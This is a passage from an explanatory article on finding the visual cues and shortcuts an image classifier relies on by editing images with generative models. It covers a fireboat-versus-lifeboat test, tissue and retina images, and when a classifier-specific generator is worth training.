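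In a more direct test of discovery, Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats after removing images of fireboats without a water jet and lifeboats with one. Their ranking put the water jet first among thousands of directions. But they had used that same direction to choose the training images, so the dictionary was certain to contain this cue, whereas it might not contain a real shortcut.

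The method still needs one image generator for each kind of image. For everyday photographs, users can download one. For tissue slides, a generator trained from scratch on 1,000 small images didn't produce good enough images, so the team adapted an existing model of tissue images. Specialised fields may have no suitable model to adapt.

### When training on the classifier still pays

For faces and pets, training a new generator is hard to justify as a first step. Ready-made models can already draw glasses, hair and collars, and in StylEx's own comparison, classifier-specific training added less than one percentage point to its flip rates on faces. A text-guided method can test the obvious cues in an afternoon.

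Training a new generator is much easier to justify for images of retinas, cells and similar subjects, where a cue may cover a few pixels and have no everyday name. A language model is unlikely to suggest such a cue, and a general-purpose generator may not draw it. If the classifier will also stay in use unchanged for years, as a medical one might, a week of training is short by comparison.

A small trial can help the investigator decide whether to train a new generator. The investigator passes a few hundred images through an existing autoencoder without editing them and compares the classifier's outputs before and after. If the classifier scores the reconstructed images of diseased retinas as healthy, the autoencoder has lost the cue. Similar outputs before and after are necessary but may not be enough. Bender and colleagues' method, for example, stores whatever its main code misses in a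 separate noise code, so it can reproduce an unedited image intact even if no control can change the detail that the main code missed. The investigator should therefore also check that edits can turn a diseased retina into a healthy one and back.

If the trial fails, training a better autoencoder on the same kind of image may be enough, and that autoencoder would work for every later classifier. If it isn't enough, the next step is to add the classifier's loss, perhaps by fine-tuning that autoencoder instead of starting again. To measure how much the classifier's loss adds, researchers could plant a faint, local shortcut in a classifier's training data, then have people who haven't been told what to look for search for it with each method, using the same number of processor-hours.
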